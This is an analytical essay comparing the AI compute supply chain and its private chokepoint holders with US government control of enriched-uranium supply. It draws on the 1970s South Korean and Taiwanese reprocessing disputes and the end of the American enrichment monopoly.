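# Private companies as holders of the AI chokepoint, compared with government control of nuclear fuel supply

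## Who controls the supply of nuclear fuel and of AI computing

Nuclear power and artificial intelligence (AI) both rely on a supply that very few producers control. Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium, and for two decades of the Cold War the United States government made and sold nearly all of it outside the communist world. AI developers need advanced chips in large data centres, which come from a short chain of private companies: ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and, in the United States, Nvidia and the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Both supplies give the US government a way to put pressure on other countries, including friendly ones. However, the government owned the uranium plants but does not own the chip companies, and two of the most important, ASML and TSMC, are foreign.

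### Enriched uranium and the reactor owner

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, which splits easily and can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one. Most power reactors use ordinary water as a coolant. The water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so these reactors need fuel with more uranium-235, usually 3 to 5 percent.

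Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. It is hard because the two main isotopes, uranium-235 and uranium-238, behave the same way chemically and differ in weight by just over 1 percent. A plant turns the uranium into a gas and sends it through a long series of porous barriers or spinning centrifuges, each of which raises the share slightly. The same process, carried further, yields uranium with about 90 percent uranium-235, the level suited to a bomb. Enriching uranium for a reactor takes more than half the effort of enriching it for a bomb, so a country or company with a civil enrichment plant is already close to being able to make weapons material.

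Reprocessing is a separate route to a bomb. While a reactor runs, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. Reprocessing also has a civil use, because plutonium can go back into reactors as fuel. A country with reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant can generate electricity but has no ready way to make a bomb. American policy tried to keep the friendly states that bought American fuel in roughly that position.

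Reactor owners did not make their own enriched uranium because early enrichment plants were enormous and used as much electricity as a large city. The governments that had such plants had built them for weapons, and no electricity company with two or three reactors could justify the expense. Every year or eighteen months, a reactor's operator shuts it down and replaces a quarter to a third of the fuel. If the new fuel does not arrive, output falls and the reactor eventually stops, while the loans that paid for the reactor still fall due. An owner could limit the effect of a missed delivery by keeping a reserve, because fresh fuel takes up little room and keeps for years. A country could also choose a heavy-water reactor of the kind Canada developed, which runs on natural uranium, but it had to make that choice before construction. Once it had built an ordinary water-cooled reactor, it needed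 a supplier of enriched uranium for the next thirty or forty years.

### Four stages of AI computing

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or compute, to make an AI model. Compute is the easiest of the three for a supplier to withhold. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that people can share data and algorithms freely, whereas a chip is a physical object that its owner can keep. They add that a few companies dominate several steps in chip production.

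The supply chain for AI computing starts with machines that use light to print billions of tiny switches onto a disc of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Air absorbs this light, so the machines work in a vacuum, and they steer the light with mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines commercially. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) puts sales of the most advanced systems at around 40 a year, with prices starting at roughly $220 million each. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon once competed but gave up. A newcomer would have to rebuild decades of know-how in lasers, optics and precision engineering, and its machines would have to run almost without fault in a working factory.

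The machines go to chipmakers, above all to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that manufactures chips other companies design. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took 72.5 percent of world foundry revenue, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea was second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent. These figures include chips for phones and laptops. TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher, since Nvidia, Google and Amazon all send it their most advanced designs. Competitors could still challenge TSMC's position. Intel and Samsung both had products of the newest generation, known as 2-nanometre, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but this has so far had little effect on revenue shares.

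Nvidia, a California company, designs AI chips that TSMC manufactures. It also supplies CUDA, the software platform that a generation of AI developers learned to use to program its chips, so a customer who changes supplier may have to rewrite code and retrain staff. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for more than 60 percent of all AI compute, which is well below ASML's share of its own market. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its in-house processors.

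These rivals are less of an alternative than they seem for a foreign government trying to avoid US control, however, because Google, Amazon and AMD, another designer of AI chips, are also American. Among the large designers that Epoch AI tracks, only Huawei, which is Chinese, is outside US jurisdiction. The US government therefore controls a good deal more of the supply at this stage than Nvidia's market share suggests.

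The last stage is the data centre. Instead of buying chips, many users of AI rent compute from a hyperscaler, a company that runs data centres around the world. According to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon had 26 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. China's Alibaba, the largest company from outside the United States, had 4 percent. These figures, too, include ordinary business computing. For AI alone, Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

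A single country can be more dependent on a few companies than the world figures suggest. Sim and colleagues report that in Britain, Amazon and Microsoft together take 70 to 80 percent of cloud revenue, and fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider in a year. They advise the British government against trying to build a rival, which they think would be costly and slow and would very probably fail, as the British-owned company UKCloud did.

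### How the two supplies compare

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that the chip industry is more concentrated than the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting governments that follow common rules, controls dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three, and often just one.

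The contrast holds for dual-use goods, such as machine tools and vacuum pumps, which a country might buy to build its own nuclear plant, but not for the fuel itself. In the 1960s, partners bought their enriched uranium from what was in practice a single seller, and no stage of the AI supply chain is more concentrated than that. Belfield's count does show that a country shut out of the chip market would find it very hard to assemble a replacement from parts, perhaps harder than another country would find it to build centrifuges.

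A reactor uses up its fuel, so a cut-off eventually stops it, but chips that a customer already owns keep working after deliveries end. The customer loses access to the next generation of chips. Belfield argues that this matters a great deal because chips are hard to stockpile, as old ones no longer keep a developer competitive after a few years, or sometimes months. A chip embargo therefore makes its target fall further behind each year relative to developers who can still buy new chips. If the customer rents compute instead of owning chips, the provider can switch off access to it.

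### Chokepoint, coercion and denial

A chokepoint is a stage of supply that one or very few suppliers control and that buyers cannot easily replace or do without. ASML's EUV machines are the clearest example. A government with power over a chokepoint can use it in two ways, which writers on export controls often treat as one.

Denial means withholding something to keep the other side from having it, whatever it does in return. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred China's technology sector from American chipmaking equipment, software and components, and from the advanced chips that AI and supercomputing need. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, call this the most significant American move of its kind. The administration wanted China to go without these goods and did not offer to lift the ban in exchange for a change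 in Chinese policy.

Coercion means threatening to withhold something to change another government's behaviour. The United States did this with reactor fuel when partners showed too much interest in reprocessing. The clearest example for chips is a "Secure Chips Agreement" that Belfield proposes, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell advanced chips in quantity only to countries that regulate powerful AI systems to an agreed standard and let an international agency verify that they do. A country that fell short would lose access but could regain it by complying.

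That last provision makes the scheme coercive. To coerce a partner, a government has to convince it that it will be cut off if it refuses and supplied if it agrees. The promise matters just as much as the threat, though writers on sanctions tend to dwell on the threat. A partner that expects to lose its chips whatever it does, or to wait two years for them even if it gives way, has no reason to give way and good reason to look for another supplier. Denial needs no such promise, so a government can be very good at denial and rather poor at coercion with the same chokepoint.

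### Legal authority over the hub

*Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), is the best-known account of how states turn commercial networks into weapons. They observe that global networks have uneven connections because newcomers tend to join where most others already are. A few hubs end up with most of the traffic and become very hard to avoid. Companies build these hubs for profit and efficiency, but governments can later use them to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut someone out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

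Under Farrell and Newman's first condition, a government can cut a country off from a network only if it has jurisdiction, meaning physical or legal authority, over the hub. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that some 11,000 financial institutions use to arrange payments. Its member banks run it as a cooperative, and its founders put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. The United States therefore needs European agreement before it can cut a country off from SWIFT.

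The second condition, which is less well known but matters more here, is that a state needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. It may lack them, or meet strong resistance at home when it tries to give such orders. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with the internet. Washington had full jurisdiction over the American companies at its centre and could oblige them to hand over information, but as of 2019 it had no domestic means of making them cut another country off.

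The AI companies differ on the first test. Nvidia and the hyperscalers answer to American law, ASML to the Dutch government and TSMC to Taiwan's. Beaumier and Cartwright explain how Washington partly overcomes the limits of its jurisdiction. They treat the semiconductor industry as four linked networks (design, raw materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips) and find the United States central only in design. In 2019 it accounted for 13 percent of world trade in assembled chips. But other countries' chips depend on American designs and know-how, and Washington has used that dependence to block sales of finished chips from factories abroad. It does this through export licences, which companies must obtain before they ship.

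The first condition does not depend on ownership. Farrell and Newman's hubs are nearly all private, and on their account a state that can command a company does not need to own it. Under that condition alone, the move from government uranium plants to private chip companies would change very little. Ownership matters for the second condition, because a company with money at stake is a likely source of resistance at home. Sim and colleagues give the example of the Dutch company ASML, which has only a handful of large customers and could, at the extreme, fail if it lost a key market. They also write that no free-market government has worked out how to persuade its companies to cooperate. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a bargaining advantage that an "actor" draws from its place in a network. That actor could be a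 company bargaining for itself, with its own government as well as with foreign ones.

In 1970 the US government owned the enrichment plants, signed the supply contracts and decided the policy, so a partner worried about its reactor fuel dealt with a single party that could both promise fuel and threaten to withhold it. A partner that wants AI chips today deals with officials who can forbid a sale and a company that wants to make it. If the officials allow the sale, the company still decides how many chips to offer and when. The company depends in turn on a Taiwanese manufacturer whose advanced production lines are full, according to TrendForce.

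## How the US government used its own fuel supply as leverage

A partner country needed several decisions from the US government to get American fuel for its reactor, and different officials made each one. The government had to enrich the uranium, reach an agreement with the partner's government, license the shipment and, in many cases, lend the money for the reactor. Each kind of refusal hurt the partner in a different way.

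### The plants and the fuel

During the Second World War the US Army built the first large enrichment plant, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, to make material for bombs. In 1946 Congress created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to take over the army's nuclear work. Congress also forbade private companies to own enriched uranium, so a company that wanted some for a reactor had to lease it from the AEC. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept this rule, as Montange (1986) recounts in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*. The AEC therefore owned the fuel even while it was in a company's reactor, and a company that could not get a lease had no other supplier.

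The US government intended other countries to depend on these plants. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered American help to countries that wanted nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but his government kept enrichment technology secret. According to *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), it did so partly to slow the spread of weapons and partly because it counted on other countries' need for American fuel as a means of control, and a country with its own plant would no longer need that fuel. When six West European states considered a joint enrichment plant in the 1950s, the United States offered them cheap and plentiful fuel, and the project stalled. The United States could make this offer because its plants had far more capacity than its weapons programme needed. France still built its own plant, which started up in the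 mid-1960s.

The AEC asked Congress to end the ban on private ownership because it feared that, as nuclear power grew, the government would have to tie up more money in fuel for reactors at home and abroad. Congress did so in 1964 with the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act. From 1969 the AEC could sell enrichment as a service. Customers supplied their own natural uranium, paid for the work and took away the enriched product as their own property.

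The government kept most of its leverage after the change because it still owned the plants. A customer now owned the fuel in its reactor and any reserve it had stored, but it still had to return to the AEC for the next load, and the AEC could decline to sign a contract. In the 1970s the AEC also began requiring customers to order well ahead of need, which committed them to it for longer.

Congress limited the AEC's pricing. Montange explains that the 1964 law required reasonable compensation for the government and barred the AEC from charging foreign customers less than American ones. The AEC therefore could not reward a cooperative ally with a price below the domestic one. But it could exclude from its initial prices the cost of plant that the government had built for weapons and that civilian customers were not using. A private company would have found that hard to match because it would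 have had to recover its own investment.

### Agreements, licences and credit

The government owned the plants, but it could supply a foreign reactor only under an agreement for cooperation with the country concerned. The country promised to use American supplies only for peaceful purposes and accepted inspections, known as safeguards, to check that it did. The president's negotiators could decline to conclude or renew an agreement, but that left the country without access to any American reactors or fuel, a severe penalty for a dispute about a single laboratory.

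Agreements could also give the United States a right of consent over reprocessing. If Washington refused consent, the partner could keep running its reactors but could not extract the plutonium from fuel it had already bought and used. The right covered only fuel with an American connection, so a country with a reprocessing plant could look for used fuel from another supplier's reactors. The wording of the agreements was also not always clear. Congress did not require American consent rights in every new agreement until it passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978. In the same law, it promised a reliable fuel supply to countries whose policies helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

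Each shipment then needed an export licence. Until 1975 the AEC issued these licences too. When Congress abolished the AEC, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over the enrichment plants and the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing. American diplomats could recommend that the Commission approve a shipment, but they could not issue the licence. A refusal blocked only that shipment, which mattered most when it was a new reactor's first load of fuel.

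The last power was over credit rather than uranium. Reactors were expensive, and the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency, lent money to foreign buyers of American goods and guaranteed loans from other lenders. The bank could turn a buyer down, the administration could withdraw a request for credit, and congressional committees could delay it. A partner that lost its credit kept the reactors it had but might not be able to buy another.

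### South Korea's reprocessing plant

The US government used most of these powers against South Korea in 1975. The country's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, had started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s. According to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr, 2017), one important cause was the Nixon administration's decision in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 soldiers from Korea. Park concluded that the Americans might one day abandon him.

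US officials learned of the programme in the autumn of 1974. They also found that Seoul was negotiating with France for a pilot reprocessing plant. The plant was small, but they calculated that in a year of uninterrupted work it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the kind dropped on Nagasaki. Two members of the White House's National Security Council staff, Lodal and Elliott, warned in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* that North Korea would press its own allies for a similar capability.

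At the same time, South Korea was building a nuclear power industry with American help. Its first power reactor, Kori-1, still needed its first load of American fuel. The American company Westinghouse, which lobbied for the sale, was to supply the second, Kori-2. The Export-Import Bank proposed to finance it with a $132 million loan and $117 million in guarantees.

The first fuel at issue was for Kori-1. In a cable of 10 June 1975, the State Department (1975) told its embassy in Seoul that the pending export licence had raised an awkward question in the administration and in Congress about what control the United States had over the reprocessing of this fuel. The department believed that the agreement for cooperation gave the United States a veto, and it asked Seoul to confirm this. Once Seoul did, the department planned to recommend that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license the fuel,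 which was due for delivery in August. The plan appears in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a set of papers that three senior State Department officials, Habib, Vest and Lord, sent to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Seoul confirmed the veto within a few weeks.

This is the closest that American officials came to using fuel as leverage in the case. Nothing in the papers shows that anyone told Seoul the licence depended on its answer, although a government with a shipment awaiting approval could easily have guessed. Seoul also gave up rather little, since it accepted the American reading of an agreement it had already signed and kept negotiating for the French plant. Habib and his colleagues pointed out that the veto would not stop the plant's construction, and that South Korea might eventually find used fuel elsewhere.

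The credits for Kori-2 were worth more, and Congress acted on them before the diplomats did. On 24 June Thomas Rees, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, wrote to the Export-Import Bank that Seoul should commit to not acquiring a reprocessing plant that it alone would control. Otherwise, he wrote, his subcommittee would probably consider it "most inadvisable" to go ahead with the financing. The Senate Banking Committee had similar concerns. The bank's president, William Casey, promised to give the committees 25 days' notice before he signed anything, and to assure them in that notice that the administration was satisfied with the safeguards.

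Congress's hostility made the threat more credible, because the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, could truthfully tell the Koreans that the loan was likely to fail whatever the administration wanted. It also weakened the promise, because State Department officials could not guarantee that the loan would be approved if Seoul gave up the plant. In a draft instruction to the embassy, *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing Plans* (1975), they wrote only that they "would hope" for approval.

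Kissinger at first rejected the proposed approach. His officials suspected that he saw it as undue pressure on an ally already unsure of American support a few months after the fall of South Vietnam. According to Burr, Lodal and Elliott had a more basic objection, which was that South Korea wanted long-term nuclear guarantees that Washington could not give, and blocking one plant would not remove that motive. Kissinger still approved the approach in August, and Sneider asked the Koreans to cancel the plant.

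On 8 September 1975 the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, refused. He said that the plant was for study and research, and that South Korea would lose credibility with France if it broke the contract. He also complained that Japan was doing the same thing, though it had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which South Korea had ratified that spring. Sneider answered that Seoul was now jeopardising the Kori-2 loan and possibly future American support for its nuclear energy programme. In October the Korean ambassador in Washington privately admitted that cancellation might be necessary if the Americans insisted, but on 23 October Lho told Sneider that the government could not cancel the contract at that stage.

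### The warning of December 1975

After this second refusal, Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, urged Kissinger to press harder. They saw "an element of bluff" in the Korean position and thought Seoul was counting on Washington to back down. Sneider had so far warned mainly that Congress would refuse the loan. Habib and Lord now wanted him to say that the administration itself would withdraw its request for the $249 million and that future nuclear cooperation with South Korea was also at risk.

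They were equally careful about what he should not threaten. The plan left alone the existing fuel contracts for Kori-1 and Kori-2, private American nuclear trade with South Korea, and the security relationship. This meant that the US would not use enriched uranium, the one item its government produced itself, as leverage. The memorandum does not explain why, but it notes that withholding nuclear help without a full public explanation could hurt US credibility as a supplier. Breaking a signed fuel contract would presumably have hurt that credibility more, because every other customer held the same kind of contract.

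The plan also offered Seoul incentives to give up the plant. In return, the United States would help it make reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium, train more of its scientists, provide enrichment and reprocessing services, and support a Korean share in a multinational reprocessing plant in East Asia. Privately, the officials were ready to accept a five-year moratorium instead of cancellation, so that Park could back down without losing face.

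The department's bureau for oceans, environment and science was not convinced. It thought South Korea might only be preparing an option, without having firmly decided to build a bomb. It also questioned how far the United States could legitimately push a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to abandon a small plant that had a plausible peaceful use. Kissinger sided with Habib and Lord on the main point. On 2 December he approved approaching the prime minister and then, if necessary, Park himself, but he put off a decision on the moratorium.

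### What Canada and France contributed

Habib and Lord acknowledged that American pressure would have been much weaker if South Korea could have turned to another supplier. Canada was negotiating to sell reactors to Seoul and shared Washington's worries, partly because India had used a Canadian reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Canadian pressure helped bring South Korea into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Canada also secured a veto over reprocessing fuel from its reactors.

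Together, the American and Canadian vetoes would have left the French plant with almost nothing to reprocess lawfully except fuel from French reactors. A recent exchange of visits between French industrialists and Korean energy officials therefore alarmed the State Department. Habib and Lord expected Paris to let Seoul reprocess fuel from any reactors France supplied, and feared that French reactors might replace later American ones and perhaps even Kori-2.

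France made it easier for Seoul to back out. A French official had told the Americans in June that there was little money in reprocessing plants and that his government would not object if Seoul cancelled, provided that the French company, Saint-Gobain, recovered its termination costs. The State Department guessed that these would be a few million dollars, far less than the credits for Kori-2. American officials disagreed about whether to ask France to cancel the sale. Some thought the request would look weak, since the United States had far more influence in Seoul than France did.

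According to the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*, Deputy Prime Minister Nam had told Sneider by 14 January 1976 that the Korean government had come a "long way" towards reversing the purchase, though he asked the Americans not to rush Seoul. A delegation from Washington was due on 22 January to continue the talks. *Falling out of nuclear suppliers*, a study of the negotiations between the United States, France and Canada, finds that Seoul decided to reverse the purchase that month but delayed the announcement to bargain for compensation. Korean foreign ministry papers described in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) also show that Park dropped his plan early in 1976 because of strong American opposition.

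### Reactor credits or the alliance?

The order of events makes it doubtful that leverage over nuclear supply produced this outcome. Seoul already knew that the Kori-2 loan was in danger when it refused in September and again in October, so the threat was not enough, at least in its milder form. Between October and January the Americans hardened the threat, took it to a higher level and sought a parallel approach from Canada. Nobody can say which change persuaded Park, because they all came within about ten weeks and Washington has kept parts of the record for that period closed.

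The alliance was a factor throughout, even though the State Department ruled out threatening it. The talking points for the December approach began with a warning that a Korean ability to produce plutonium "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". Although an American diplomat could call this a prediction about Congress and public opinion, a Korean official could hardly ignore what it implied, because South Korea relied on American troops for defense against the North.

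Later accounts attribute South Korea's reversal mainly to its alliance with the United States. According to a 1978 CIA report examined in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park ended the French talks to avoid friction with the United States and suspended the weapons programme itself only in December 1976. The institute adds that Washington even threatened to break off the alliance, especially after 1975. SIPRI compares four countries that the United States pressed to give up sensitive nuclear plants. South Korea and Taiwan, which depended heavily on the United States for their defence, cancelled their contracts, while Pakistan and Brazil resisted.

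That comparison suggests that the alliance mattered, but it does not isolate the alliance's effect, because Brazil and Pakistan also depended less than South Korea on American nuclear supply. Pakistan's only power reactor was a Canadian type that ran on natural uranium, so it did not need American enrichment. West Germany had offered Brazil eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing plants. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, reviews the Korean, Brazilian, Pakistani and Iranian cases and concludes that optimism about America's power to dissuade countries from making nuclear fuel is misplaced.

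Most likely, the alliance made Park unwilling to defy Washington indefinitely, and the reactor credits gave Washington a penalty it could threaten openly. A threat to withdraw troops would have strengthened the case for a Korean bomb, because Park had told *The Washington Post* in June 1975 that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost the protection of American ones. Withholding money for a power station put pressure on him without making the country less safe. It also gave the officials in Seoul who cared most about electricity a reason to argue against the French reprocessing plant. American intelligence in the summer had suggested that Korean atomic energy officials were willing to pay the French termination costs to protect their reactor programme.

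### Taiwan in 1976 and 1977

Taiwan depended on the United States even more than South Korea did, but the documents show that Washington made less use of nuclear supply as leverage against it. Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor of the same type India used for its bomb. In 1973, after reports that Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with European companies, an American team warned Taiwan's foreign minister that nuclear cooperation would be at risk unless Taiwan removed any ambiguity about its intentions. He said his government had dropped the idea. By the summer of 1976, the Ford administration had learned of new talks between Taiwan and European firms about reprocessing equipment (Carnegie Endowment 2007).

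In September 1976 Ambassador Leonard Unger formally protested and insisted that Taiwan do no reprocessing. Taiwan's government promised to stop all related activities, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo repeated the promise to Unger in person. But early in 1977 inspectors found suspicious work at Taiwan's nuclear research institute. In March the Carter administration drew up a much longer list of demands. Taiwan was to place all its nuclear facilities under its agreement with the United States, end any work that led towards weapons material, hand over its plutonium and temporarily shut down the research reactor. Chiang gave in that April. An American note in the State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977) confirms that the reactor was still idle in December and was to remain so until the two governments agreed on its used fuel, safeguards and research programme.

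*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes no document from these two years that contains an explicit threat to stop fuel for Taiwan's power reactors. The closest is the 1973 warning, which covered nuclear cooperation in general and so would have included fuel. But key records were missing when Burr wrote, because the government had not released an account of Unger's meeting with Chiang in the spring of 1977 or the text of the agreements that followed. The licence for Taiwan's first power reactor was also under discussion in Washington that May, so Chiang's officials had reason to worry about their electricity supply whether or not anyone mentioned it. A threat to stop fuel had no clear legal basis until the 1978 Act, which let the president's officials suspend nuclear exports to a country that broke its safeguards or its agreement.

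Taiwan's military weakness seems a better explanation for what happened. Chiang complained in 1978 that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", which he attributed to Taiwan's vulnerability and its unusual relationship with Washington. But giving way did not settle the matter. American inspectors suspected secret enrichment work in 1978, and in 1988 they found that the institute had broken earlier understandings by building a new laboratory for handling radioactive material. Washington then had the research reactor shut down.

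### A seller without shareholders

The government used its fuel sparingly, but the Korean papers suggest one benefit of owning the supply. Habib and Lord listed ERDA, which ran the enrichment plants, with the Defense Department and the arms control agency among the agencies that had so far favoured strong opposition to the reprocessing plant. ERDA took this position even though it stood to lose future fuel orders if an angry South Korea turned to French reactors. A private company facing the same loss would have had a reason to argue for leniency.

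ERDA could do this partly because it had no investors to satisfy. The law required the government to recover its costs, so lost sales still mattered. But when the federal enrichment business was in serious trouble in the 1980s, after foreign competitors had broken its monopoly, the Department of Energy set out to write off about $4 billion of a $7.5 billion investment. As Montange points out, the loss fell on taxpayers rather than on shareholders who had chosen to take the risk. A government that can spread a loss across taxpayers is freer to give up a customer for the sake of its foreign policy.

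Government ownership of the enrichment plants also strengthened the promise of supply. American diplomats could offer South Korea enrichment services from federal plants, and their decision to leave the existing fuel contracts alone made that offer more believable. This advantage applied only to the uranium. The diplomats still needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the fuel licence, Congress for the credits, and Westinghouse for the reactor.

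American officials came close to giving up ownership of the plants as well. In the early 1970s the AEC encouraged private companies to enter the enrichment business, which SIPRI thinks would have reduced fuel supply's role in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The companies lost interest when the growth of nuclear power slowed and the investment began to look too risky. The government also began to reconsider after India's nuclear test.

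## Commercial interests inside nuclear supply

American companies sold many of the reactors that made partner countries dependent on American fuel. By the end of the 1960s, Westinghouse had sold eight power reactors to seven foreign countries and General Electric had sold eleven to eight countries, according to Neff and Jacoby's *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (1979). The US government supported the companies with loans and diplomacy. The companies' interest in exports increased the government's leverage in some cases and weakened it in others.

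### Westinghouse and the Korean order

Westinghouse could not finance the sale of Kori-1, the reactor whose first fuel became a bargaining point in 1975, without the U.S. government. In April 1968 the American ambassador in Seoul, William Porter, sent a cable urging the State Department to back an American bid. *How the South Korean Energy Program Has Been Saving the U.S. Nuclear* (Shorrock, 1982) draws on this cable and hundreds of others that the government released under the Freedom of Information Act. Porter listed the benefits to American companies first, then extra fuel sales, national prestige, and a visible monument to American aid. He did not mention any influence the sale might give Washington over South Korea's nuclear plans.

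The Export-Import Bank hesitated to lend because the loans were large and the Korean economy was weak. Westinghouse and the State Department lobbied the bank, and by September 1968 it was prepared to lend, though its officials thought they were stretching their rules to the limit. Hayes, Shorrock and Zarsky (1984) quote a former Westinghouse project director in *Korea* who described the loan offer as part of the American defence commitment to the country.

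In July 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers told the embassy to warn Seoul that if it chose a supplier from another country, the bank did not intend to lend similar sums for other Korean projects. Shorrock believes this threat won Westinghouse the contract, but the offer of credit probably did more. One of his own documents shows that in May the company's president had already thanked the bank for a statement of interest the previous October, which he said had encouraged Korea to choose Westinghouse.

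Washington first threatened Seoul over Export-Import Bank credit because it wanted to sell a reactor. Six years later, it did so again to stop a reprocessing plant. The reactor sale had made this later pressure possible.

The bank's lending grew as reactor orders in the United States dried up. Hayes and colleagues report that it provided $4.7 billion in loans and guarantees for nuclear exports to Asia between 1973 and 1982, almost half of it for South Korea. They call this a bailout of the industry. When President Carter visited Seoul in June 1979, reactor contracts were a major part of the agenda. A government this eager to sell will find it harder to convince a buyer that it would cancel a sale.

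The companies also helped create their own competitors. Westinghouse licensed its reactor design to the French company Framatome, which at first built only for France but in 1974 sold four reactors to Belgium and Iran.

Competition of this kind made export licensing a commercial problem. In December 1975 General Electric (1975) wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about an order for two nuclear plants in South Africa, where its remaining rivals were Framatome and a German company. The buyer wanted proof that bidders had their export licences. An American company could not provide it until the Commission, an independent agency, had decided whether to grant the licence.

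### How the enrichment monopoly ended

In 1973, partly to encourage private enrichment plants, the AEC began requiring customers to order a reactor's first fuel eight years ahead and commit to ten years of deliveries. Electricity companies that feared a shortage rushed to sign contracts.

By 30 June 1974 the AEC had signed or pending contracts to fuel 364,000 megawatts of power stations, about 44,000 more than its plants could supply, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. It had stopped signing contracts on 9 June. In August it signed contracts with some of the waiting customers and stopped accepting new long-term orders. It offered 45 foreign applicants only conditional contracts, which would take effect if American regulators approved recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. President Nixon promised that these customers would get their fuel either way.

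Because the AEC owned the capacity, it could decide who got the last of it. While other customers waited, it signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran because Nixon had made promises to those countries. After consulting the State Department, it also moved five firm contracts from Japan to France, Germany and Spain, which would otherwise have received almost nothing. However, GAO warned in 1975 that the halt might encourage customers to find other suppliers, and that the United States could lose the influence over nuclear policy that came with being the main supplier.

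Montange goes further and argues that the halt forced foreign governments to build plants of their own, but the European ventures began before it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up the enrichment company Urenco in 1970, and France and its partners founded Eurodif in 1972. West European electricity companies had also been signing contracts with the Soviet Union since 1970. The halt brought these ventures customers and strengthened the case for them.

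Neff and Jacoby trace the weakening of the American enrichment monopoly partly to commercial rivalry. European companies were starting to compete with Westinghouse and General Electric for reactor orders, and probably thought the American hold on fuel put them at a disadvantage. In 1971 Washington proposed a multinational approach to new enrichment plants, but insisted on protecting American sales of components and keeping every market open to American enrichment. This seems only to have confirmed European suspicions. The pursuit of American sales had therefore begun to undermine the government's monopoly well before the AEC ran out of capacity.

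By 1974, General Electric had asked the AEC for permission to buy enrichment from the Soviet Union for its foreign customers. The AEC's letter about the request appears in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Omnibus Legislation* (1974). General Electric wanted 3.5 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) over twenty years, enough to refuel a large reactor about 35 times. The AEC was inclined to agree. It reasoned that Europeans were already buying directly from the Soviets, and that a refusal could mean fewer orders for General Electric and fewer jobs for Americans.

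In *National Security Decision Memorandum 250*, Kissinger recorded that Nixon had approved the purchase of nuclear fuel from Soviet plants by an unnamed American company, almost certainly General Electric. The fuel could go only to countries that had an agreement for cooperation with the United States and accepted international inspections. The US government thus kept its conditions on how customers used the fuel, but let an American company make those customers dependent on Soviet plants.

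Neff and Jacoby estimated that American contracts still covered about 90 percent of demand outside the communist countries in 1979. That figure includes the United States' own reactors and does not show how much the position in Europe had changed. In 1977 Joseph Nye, a State Department official, told a Senate subcommittee that two-thirds of the uranium then fuelling West European plants had been enriched in Soviet plants, according to NZPA's *Soviets’ $200M nuclear business*.

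The rigid contracts of 1973 also weakened American leverage by leaving customers with surplus fuel. Customers had ordered fuel for reactors that they then delayed or never built, so many electricity companies in industrial countries had enough stock to last one or two years, or more. Neff and Jacoby estimated that a country that lost its enrichment supply could go several years before its electricity output fell significantly, though countries with small nuclear programmes had less time.

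### Tarapur and the French fuel

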